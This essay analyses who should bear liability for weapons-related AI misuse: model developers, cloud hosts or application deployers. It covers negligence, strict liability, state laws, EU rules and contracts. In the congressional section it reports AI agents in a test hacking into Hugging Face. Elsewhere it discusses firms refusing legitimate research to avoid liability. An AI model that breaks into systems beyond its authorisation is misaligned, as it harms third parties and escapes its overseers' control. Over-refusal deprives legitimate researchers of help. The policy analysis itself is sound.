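# Who should be liable for catching weapons-related misuse of AI: model developers, cloud providers or application deployers

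## The layers between a model and its user, and what liability means

Liability for weapons-related misuse of AI concerns which companies must try to catch a person who uses, or tries to use, a model to prepare an attack, and which must pay the victims if nobody does. The misuse can involve firearms, explosives, biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or destructive cyber operations. Assigning liability is difficult because an AI product usually involves several companies. A model developer trains the model and decides how to release it. A hosting provider, such as a cloud service, runs it for others. An application deployer builds a product on it and deals with the product's users.

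*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes early machine learning as work that a single organisation, often a single researcher, did from end to end. Companies then began to buy in data, and later training. After 2022, general-purpose models made it cheap to build on somebody else's system. Hopkins and colleagues regard this as healthy specialisation, but they warn that it blurs responsibility and makes liability harder to assign. Part of the problem is technical, because when one company adapts another's model, their contributions blend and are hard to separate.

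### One request, several companies

For example, a student might type a question into a chemistry tutoring app owned by a small firm. The app sends the question through a gateway to a cloud service, which runs a large developer's model.

The tutoring firm holds the student's account, adds its own instructions to the question, and can filter the text before sending it on. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks such firms to use a moderation filter, attack their own product in testing, and keep humans overseeing it. OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that the firm attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a stable code for each end user. The firm can make it by scrambling an email address so that it contains no personal information.

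A gateway passes requests from many applications to many models. OpenRouter, a company that runs one, combines the application's identifier for a user into its own scrambled identifier and sends that to the model's host when the host requires one. If the application supplies no identifier, all the application's users look like a single account to the host, and one person's misconduct can get all of them blocked. By default, OpenRouter records the size and timing of a request but, with some exceptions, not its text.

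The next layer is the cloud provider. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's. If the checks find a possible breach, AWS may email the customer for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not answer. AWS does not give the developer the traffic it stores for these checks. Its customer here is the tutoring firm or the gateway, not the student, and AWS tells customers that they are responsible for whatever their end users type.

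The last layer is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse some requests. That training stays in place wherever the model runs. A developer that also runs the model on its own service can check requests and cut off access. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and may delay an answer while it checks further. When it is confident of a violation, it blocks the safety identifier. If a whole organisation keeps crossing the higher risk thresholds, OpenAI sends a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends that organisation's access.

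Many real chains are shorter. With ChatGPT, OpenAI trains the model, runs the product and holds the accounts, so it has all the controls for catching misuse. It still rents computers, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records its commitment to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

In a second arrangement, the developer sells its model through a cloud provider. One chain that Cen and colleagues found runs from OpenAI through Azure to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and then to ByteDance's users, so two companies stand between OpenAI and those users.

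Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and someone who runs it on a private computer needs no application firm, gateway or cloud provider. The model keeps the developer's training until someone changes it, but the developer doesn't monitor how it is used. Cloud providers can also host open-weight models, and may treat them differently. AWS stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models to look for abuse, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

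### Four tasks inside "catching misuse"

Catching misuse involves at least four tasks: blocking a request, detecting a pattern across many requests, cutting off a user, and telling the authorities. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes all four for ChatGPT, each with its own threshold. OpenAI trains the model to refuse instructions that could meaningfully enable violence. Automated systems look for warning signs that no single message would reveal, and trained staff review what the systems flag. Staff revoke a user's access when they find a serious enough offence. OpenAI notifies the police only when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

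A company that controls every layer can detect misuse and still fail to stop or report it. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). One of the lawsuits gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account, but the attacker opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The company had considered alerting the police and decided against it, according to the Associated Press (2026).

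When several companies run the layers, the tasks are divided further. Any company that handles the text of a request can in principle block it, but detecting a pattern requires a view across many conversations. Cutting off a person requires control of the account, and even OpenAI depends on application firms for this. It can block a safety identifier, but it tells those firms that the block works only if they stop the same person from opening a new account. Reporting a person to the police requires a name, and a developer that holds only a scrambled code can report little more than which application the request came from.

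The law also treats reporting unevenly. OpenAI notes that it and other leading developers have a legal duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but it uses its own criteria to decide when to report threats of violence. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the companies should not be left to regulate themselves on this.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the whole chain similarly in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. Deployers fit the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own purposes best. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft helped to fund, conclude that putting the full burden on any one party would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. They seem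 right about what each party knows, but their conclusion needs more argument, because the law quite often holds people liable for things they could not have known about.

### What "liable" can mean

Suppose a user of the tutoring app prepares an attack with its help and causes $10 million of harm. The victims sue.

Under negligence, a company owes damages only if the claimant shows that it failed to take reasonable care. The tutoring firm would have to pay if it left off a filter that any sensible firm would have switched on.

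Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it was careful. Victims would still have to show that the company's product caused the harm and, in most product cases, that the product was defective. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components.

Under secondary liability, a company is legally responsible for a wrong that someone else committed. If the cloud service knew what the user was planning and kept serving the account, the victims could argue that it helped the user.

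Under joint and several liability, victims can collect their full damages from any one of the companies liable for the harm. Say the tutoring firm and the developer are both at fault and the tutoring firm has only $1 million. The victims may collect the whole $10 million from the developer, which must then try to recover the tutoring firm's share. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), American product liability works roughly this way, with everyone in the chain of sale liable to the injured person and the companies sorting out afterwards who ultimately pays.

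The Tumbler Ridge suits combine two of these ideas. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and people present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in September. The plaintiffs accuse the company of failing to notify the police, which is a complaint about care, and of aiding and abetting the attack, which is secondary liability. The later complaints also allege that public-relations officials overrule safety staff on such referrals, but OpenAI told Bond that this is false. The company has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The government of British Columbia is suing as well. In early December a California judge ordered the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT made public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge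 shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The court's decision, whatever it is, will give little guidance on how to divide a loss between companies, since only one company stood between the model and the user.

Making a company pay damages to victims is only one way to hold it to account. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a duty even if nobody has been hurt, and the money usually goes to the state. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would put a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind chatbots, as Ridder reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). The EU's AI Act also works through regulatory duties, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains are divided among providers of models, providers of systems and deployers. The term "deployer" can mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that applies the Act's terms to 1,901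 AI incidents, defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority. In those terms, a school that gives its pupils the tutoring app is the deployer, and the tutoring firm, which sells the app under its own name, is a provider.

Contracts supply a third kind of penalty. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid the development, procurement or use of weapons, and Databricks, a data platform, passes the same text on to its own customers. A firm that breaches these terms can lose access to the model within days, which may hurt it more than a fine. On its cybersecurity models, OpenAI may suspend a single suspicious user if the application sends safety identifiers, and the entire organisation if it does not, so application firms have a good commercial reason to send them. But cutting off access does not compensate anyone, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)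 notes that contracts allocate losses between companies and not to the person harmed. Drawing on the economics of accident law, it also warns that where several parties could each reduce a risk, any party that the rule does not hold liable will tend to spend too little on reducing it.

### Why weapons are a hard case

Liability works best where accidents are common, losses are modest and bad conduct is easy to recognise, as with car insurance. Weapons-related misuse of AI is rare, can cause very large losses and is hard to recognise.

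Weapons-related misuse of AI is rare, so most alarms are false. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and ten come from people planning an attack, a filter that catches all ten and wrongly flags just one innocent request in a thousand will raise about 100,000 alarms, of which about one in 10,000 is real. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones also give far more false alarms than real ones. Courts also see few cases because misuse is rare, so companies cannot learn from past judgments what counts as reasonable care.

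The possible harm may exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $1 million a year to society, but only $5,000 a year to a firm with $50 million in assets, because the firm can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Raising the damages above $10 billion would not make the safeguard worth more to the firm, which already couldn't pay the full amount.

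Legitimate work looks much like misuse, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask some of the same questions. AWS concedes that safety mechanisms of this kind cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of police analysts reviewing threats. OpenAI runs a special access programme for life-science organisations that need a less restricted version of its services. A company that fears liability can always protect itself by refusing more requests, and the researchers it turns away cannot sue over the refusal.

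### How many companies a rule would reach

If small firms cannot pay, the position of large firms in the network of AI companies matters. Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of all ties. The share is 84.6% for ties involving models and 85.5% for those involving chips and computing power. By another standard measure, the network of 1,204 companies linked by models is as concentrated as if about 28 companies held all the ties in equal shares. Concentration has risen even as more companies have joined.

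Cen and colleagues began their search from 36 large model providers, so large model providers were bound to look central in these figures. The researchers also counted relationships, not sales, and expect that the industry would look even more concentrated if measured by revenue.

A liability duty on developers or cloud providers would fall mostly on a few dozen firms that a regulator could know by name, while a duty on application deployers would fall on thousands. The same company can also operate in several layers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all among the six companies with the most supply ties, each run a cloud, train models and sell applications, so a rule aimed at one layer will often apply to a firm that also operates in the others.

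Five positions compete over where the duty and the bill should go:

- Model developers should be liable, because they create the capability and can build safeguards in before anyone else touches it.
- Application deployers should be liable, because they choose what the product is for and deal with the person using it.
- Cloud and hosting providers should have duties to know their customers and cut off dangerous ones, because they control the machines.
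- Only the wrongdoer should pay, along with any company that knew about the misuse and carried on.
- The layers should share liability according to what each could have done, with the largest share on whichever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

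## The case for making model developers liable

Only the developer can decide how capable the model becomes at chemistry or hacking, and whether to release it. The developer can also test for dangerous abilities before any application firm has seen the model. A small firm that runs a chemistry tutor can switch on a filter, but it has no good way to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Having thousands of such firms try would be wasteful and somewhat dangerous.

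A developer's safeguards also protect many applications at once. Refusals trained into a model carry over to every application that uses it. Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, cover every application that uses the developer's own service, but not always those that reach the model through a cloud provider. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, relies on this reasoning in a template bill for US states. The bill would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable) as its manufacturer, because the developer can test and safeguard it.

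Developers can also usually pay damages. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a handful of companies at the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and notes that they and their cloud partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. A company of that size has much more to lose from a judgment than a small application deployer, such as a tutoring firm. Still, no company could pay for the harm from an engineered pandemic, and a liability rule that ignores this will do little about the worst weapons.

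### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has given the most developed answer to that problem. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil starts from the fact that a developer and its customers share the gains from a model, while part of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Weil argues that liability addresses this directly by making the developer pay for those risks.

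According to Weil's summary of the argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current US law falls short of this because victims must prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages (money beyond the victim's loss) only in narrow circumstances.

If nobody knows how to make a model refuse dangerous requests reliably, a developer can take every known precaution, release the model anyway and owe nothing under negligence law. Weil wants strict liability instead, so that the developer has to weigh the remaining risk when deciding whether to release the model. Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, whom the law already holds strictly liable because these activities are uncommon and stay dangerous however carefully people do them.

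Strict liability alone cannot make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what anyone could pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes, and proposes making developers pay for the risk beforehand, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a weakness in a released model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 million, but ordinary damages would make the developer bear very little of it, because the developer could not pay $1 trillion. Suppose the same weakness also has a one-in-100 chance of causing a smaller incident that does $20 million of harm. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller incident happens, the developer's expected cost rises by $10 million,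 which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

Weil would add punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the smaller harm that occurred would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon with a model's help would probably qualify, because the same gap in the safeguards might let a more competent person succeed. A shooting that someone planned with a chatbot probably would not, because it doesn't show how a model could contribute to a loss too large to compensate.

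The proposal has two weak points. First, Weil concedes that companies might learn to eliminate the small incidents that trigger punitive damages without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. Second, the awards may be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is fifty times the loss. Legislation authorising such awards would still be subject to that constitutional limit.

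Compulsory insurance avoids part of this problem. By February 2026, Weil's framework included insurance requirements that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A start-up with a dangerous model could no longer rely on being too poor to be worth suing, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect the safeguards before release.

### What American courts could do already

Developers already face a considerable risk of liability under existing law. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explain why in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). To win a negligence suit, a victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the developer's legal responsibility.

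The second step gives developers a reason to keep up with one another's safety practices. Developers that skip the industry's best practices, such as rigorous adversarial testing and strong safeguards against misuse, substantially increase their exposure to liability. If one company runs a good classifier for biological weapons, victims can argue that a rival should have had one too. The later steps are less certain when a third party misuses the model, and RAND's researchers expect that states may treat such cases very differently. The study therefore supports a duty of care on developers, but it does not show that they would always have to pay damages.

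Ramakrishnan's 2026 article defends negligence as the main rule and opposes general strict liability, but proposes making negligence easier to prove. Victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model behaved much as a criminal would or clearly broke legitimate expectations of safe performance. This might help victims if the model assisted an attacker after its developer had promised it would refuse. It would help less if the attacker had disguised the request as ordinary research.

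Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most about harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Weil would hold the developer liable for it, since the developer chose to release the model. Ramakrishnan worries that this would discourage activities that mostly benefit other people, so Ramakrishnan would leave the loss with the victim unless the state steps in. Ramakrishnan also considers liability inadequate without regulation before release, while Weil wants liability to play the central role.

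### Duties already in force, and a European deadline

Two American states have placed duties specifically on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to follow what they publish, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. These risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

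Neither law gives victims a right to damages. Together they establish who must look for the danger but not who must pay for harm, although a court could judge a developer against its published safety plan. Congress could also displace both laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the draft would also make the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers national. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

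The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait to claim under the new rules, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Models already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

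The directive covers software whether customers download it or use it online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A model inside an application can count as a component. If a defect in the model makes the tutoring app defective, an injured person can claim from both the developer and the tutoring firm. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's act, such as a criminal's, contributed to the harm.

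Victims still have to show that the model was defective. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, courts will ask whether it was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. A model that gives weapons instructions to anyone who asks would surely fail that test. It is much harder to say whether a model would fail because one determined person got around good safeguards, and no court has yet applied the new rules. The directive also compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and loss of private property or data, so a company whose factory an attacker shuts down would need another legal claim.

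### The push in Congress

At a hearing he chaired on September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked why the law should not simply make companies pay for the damage their products cause. The hearing was about AI agents that hack, and its main example was a July incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

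The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Under that law, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The bill would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable under different tests (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the bill had been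 introduced, but the senators' press release mentioned only that it had been announced.

This bill is a modest step towards making developers liable for weapons-related misuse. It covers hacking, so it would apply to destructive cyber operations but not to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would hold developers to a standard close to ordinary negligence, with criminal penalties. The incident that prompted it doesn't help much in deciding how to divide responsibility, because OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself.

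Other proposals go further. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged senators at the hearing to consider strict liability where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. In October, Representative Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

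The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin announced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but they could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the tutoring example, the small firm could try to get out of the case, and the victims would then pursue the developer.

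The White House also says it favours liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But he argues that existing law is enough. Weil disagrees and, according to Stanciuc, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and leave nobody liable. Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) that several Republicans at Hawley's hearing worried more about falling behind China. The prospects for liability legislation may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes (2026), though President Trump could veto them.

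### The criminal's own act

The developer's best defence is that a criminal carried out the attack. American courts have accepted this argument from manufacturers. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, victims sued fertiliser makers. Federal appeals courts rejected the claims, largely because the bombers' deliberate crimes broke the chain of causation.

Those cases are a serious obstacle, but courts have not always decided that way. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site to hide a theft. The Alaska Supreme Court still held the site's owners strictly liable because it did not think the thieves' act extraordinary enough to excuse the owners. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime also does not excuse a careless party if the likelihood of that crime is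 what made the conduct careless. Safeguards against weapons misuse exist only because some users will be criminals, so this principle covers a developer that neglects them.

A developer that runs its own model is also better placed than a fertiliser maker to catch misuse, since it receives users' questions and can refuse to answer. This argument is weaker when a cloud provider runs the model and the developer never receives the request. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings. The case may test how far courts will go in holding developers liable.

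Victims must also show that the model made a difference. The attacker may have found the same information in a library, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. Stored conversations can help by showing what the attacker could not do before asking the model. If the attacker consulted several models and nobody can tell which one mattered, a court might apply market-share liability, which divides a loss among producers in proportion to their sales. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) examines this doctrine among others. It suits AI badly, though, because one company's model may refuse requests that another's answers, so companies with equal sales may pose different risks.

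### Foresight and the temptation not to look

Developers will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen weapons misuse, since they test for it and forbid it in their terms. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. On that view, a developer need not have predicted which chemical an attacker would ask about. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed about AI agents that hack, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance. California makes a related argument in its November 16, 2026 suit, which accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

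The same reasoning gives developers a motive to know less. A test showing that a model has dangerous knowledge of biology may later become the victims' best evidence, and a company that never ran the test has no such record. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on liability, because society depends on the developers themselves to discover these risks. Strict liability reduces the temptation, since the developer pays whether or not it knew, but the records could still help to prove that the model contributed to the attack.

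One remedy is to offer companies immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls a "carrot". But immunity deprives victims of compensation. Compulsory testing seems the better remedy, because it prevents companies from choosing to stay ignorant and still lets victims claim damages. Developer liability therefore works best as a supplement to laws like SB 53 and would be a rather poor replacement for them.

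### Changes after release

An application firm may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the firm's own data. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the firm doesn't intend it. It seems unfair to hold the developer liable for a safeguard that somebody else removed, and the proposals mostly reflect this. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer no longer counts as the manufacturer once a third party has substantially altered the model. The EU directive makes whoever substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control liable as its manufacturer.

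Much then depends on the word "substantially". The developer should remain responsible if the tutoring firm only adds instructions telling the model to be patient with teenagers, but responsibility should move to the firm if it trains the model to answer questions it used to refuse. Between these cases, a developer that sells fine-tuning on its own service has a weak claim to be excused, because it can test the altered model before the customer uses it. The claim is stronger for open-weight models, which people can alter on their own machines, but the developer still knew when it published the files that some people would remove the safeguards.

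### Losing useful science

A developer that pays for every misuse may withdraw services that do much more good than harm. Suppose a biology feature earns its developer $2 million a year and gives society $50 million in benefits, while misuse costs an average of $5 million a year even with reasonable safeguards. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $3 million a year on the feature and drop it, and society would forgo a net $45 million. Under negligence, the developer would keep the feature, because it would not be liable for misuse that occurred despite reasonable safeguards. This is why Ramakrishnan argues that a liability rule should take account of benefits the developer does not capture.

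The argument depends on how much of the feature's benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer. If laboratories would pay $8 million for the feature, the developer can raise its prices to cover the cost of misuse and keep offering it. Higher prices won't cover that cost if most of the benefit goes to patients and later researchers who pay the developer nothing. Basic medical research often seems to benefit people in this way, so the state would have to subsidise access for it or accept that some of that access will disappear.

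Developers can also reduce the expected harm without withdrawing the feature by offering it only to institutions they have checked, as OpenAI does for some life-science organisations. This would preserve most professional research but burden students, independent scientists and laboratories in countries where checks are difficult. A legislature could limit that burden by applying strict liability only to models that show dangerous abilities in compulsory tests, and only to harm from those abilities. Negligence rules would still apply to help with ordinary chemistry homework.

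## The case for making application deployers liable

A question about how toxic gas spreads through a building is routine from a ventilation engineer but alarming from someone who has just described a grudge against a colleague. The model developer may receive only the question. The application deployer knows what its product is for, who opened the account and how they paid, and it may know where they work. If the danger of a request depends on who is asking and why, there is a good case for making the deployer responsible for catching misuse, because it is best placed to find out.

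Deployers can also be much stricter than developers while losing little business. A hotel-booking assistant can reject every question about pathogens without losing customers. The developer can't do that across its whole service, because vaccine researchers use the same model. OpenAI suggests that application firms narrow what users can enter, for example by offering a menu instead of a text box, and return answers from an approved set where possible. It also advises them to make users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Liability for misuse would give deployers a reason to take these steps.

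The argument is stronger for AI agents, which use software tools as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells firms whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed action with what the client has authorised, hold risky ones for human approval, and keep records. OpenAI can approve a firm to use its cyber models, but the firm decides which tools the agent can use and which computers it can access.

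### Whether safety belongs to the model

Safety engineers have long assessed a system in the setting where people use it, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to language models. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell good uses from bad ones.

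Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. The malicious content is all in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails. They say much the same about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that had to rule out helping an attacker would have to refuse to help with bioengineering altogether.

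They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners can inspect attachments, for example, and a company that hosts a model can review an account after the fact. They consider such a review much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an attack may already have revealed their purpose.

This is better evidence that the model lacks the context to recognize misuse than that deployers should be liable for catching it. The firm behind an email-writing app has no more information about the attachment than the model has, so the missing context may be unavailable to every AI company in the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, but they don't propose making application firms liable. They call the question of responsibility "extremely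 messy" and think developers should morally bear some of the cost.

In his May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe accepts that many safeguards belong in the application or its surroundings, but argues that others work best in the model and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor concede something similar in a footnote. They think it worthwhile for developers to refuse all nudity, even though a model can't tell whether a person in an intimate image consented, because the refusals have few downsides.

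That concession matters a great deal for weapons, because whether a model should refuse a whole category of requests depends on how many innocent people would lose out. Refusing every request to write an email would be absurd, but very few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and a developer can serve those few through a special programme. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) also treats a model's ability to explain bomb-making as something researchers assess apart from any particular application. The argument from context is therefore weakest for the most extreme requests and strongest for the far more common questions about ordinary chemistry, biology and computer security.

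Developers have since put much of their protection outside the trained model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes a team that monitors use, filters that block some answers as the model produces them, and programmes through which security and life-science users can apply for looser filters. These programmes give Anthropic context that its model lacks. But Anthropic runs them itself, so it can learn who is asking without relying on an application firm. OpenAI also decides for itself who gets such access. Organisations in its Trusted Access programme for security work can use their access for approved internal staff in workspaces they manage but, according to OpenAI, cannot extend it to their customers.

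The essay's cyber argument is weaker now. An agent that breaks into a network can observe the system it is attacking, unlike a model that writes an innocent-looking email. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026. Context still matters, because a hired security tester and an intruder may take identical steps, and the agent can't easily check whether the owner agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that openly released models added little risk in finding software flaws. OpenAI now rates its GPT-6 Cyber model "Critical" for cybersecurity, above "High". That model is closed, so the rating doesn't refute a finding about open ones, but a 2024 estimate of what models add to an attacker's abilities is too old to rely on.

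### What the trade bodies propose

BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a June 2026 proposal from a trade body for business software companies, would give each company duties that fit its role. BSA distinguishes developers, who know how they built the model, from integrators, who put it into a product, and deployers, who use the product for a purpose. It considers the deployer generally best placed to understand how people use the system, to review its answers and to receive complaints. BSA compares this division of duties to privacy law, which places different duties on the company that decides why to process personal data and the supplier that processes it on that company's instructions.

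Under both BSA's proposal and the EU's AI Act, the "deployer" is often not the firm that built the application. If a school buys the chemistry tutor for its pupils, BSA would call the school the deployer and the tutoring firm an integrator. BSA also says that integrators usually lack direct insight into how deployers use their products. Its proposal could therefore place the duty on the school rather than the tutoring firm, even though the school is even less able to recognise someone preparing an attack. The argument for making the tutoring firm responsible is much stronger if it sells directly to students, because it then has the customer relationship.

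The proposal would benefit BSA's industry, which sells software to other businesses, by making those customers responsible for how the software is used. BSA's examples are ordinary business tasks, such as deciding on loans and summarising documents. In those cases the company using the system wants it to work properly and will report problems, which someone planning an attack will not do.

Small software firms start from the same principle but reach a conclusion that suits them instead. The App Association's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) assigns responsibility to those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk. It asks developers of general-purpose models to look for safety problems and explain their models' limits, and asks deployers to follow the instructions they receive. But it adds that smaller organisations find risks harder to manage, and that governments should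 base requirements for small businesses on demonstrated harms. The App Association (2025) represents thousands of small software companies, which would bear much of the cost of deployer liability.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for biological weapons because the first harm could be catastrophic, although it is reasonable for a scheduling app that sometimes books the wrong room. The association's point about ability is stronger, because a firm with ten employees may know who its users are but have nobody who can judge a question about virology.

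### How contracts pass responsibility down

Developers already make application firms responsible by contract. Under the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what end users do through their applications. Customers promise not to let those users break the law or OpenAI's policies. OpenAI may ask a customer to suspend a user who breaks the agreement, and may suspend the user itself if the customer is slow to act.

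Under the same agreement, if victims sue OpenAI over something related to the customer's application, the customer must defend OpenAI and pay what the victims win. This promise is called an indemnity. The agreement caps most other claims between the two companies at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. A tutoring firm that spent $20,000 on the service could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI on most claims, but could owe OpenAI an unlimited sum if a student's misuse of the app led to a lawsuit. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced in the contract archive ConductAtlas, similarly make customers cover claims that arise when their users breach the usage policy.

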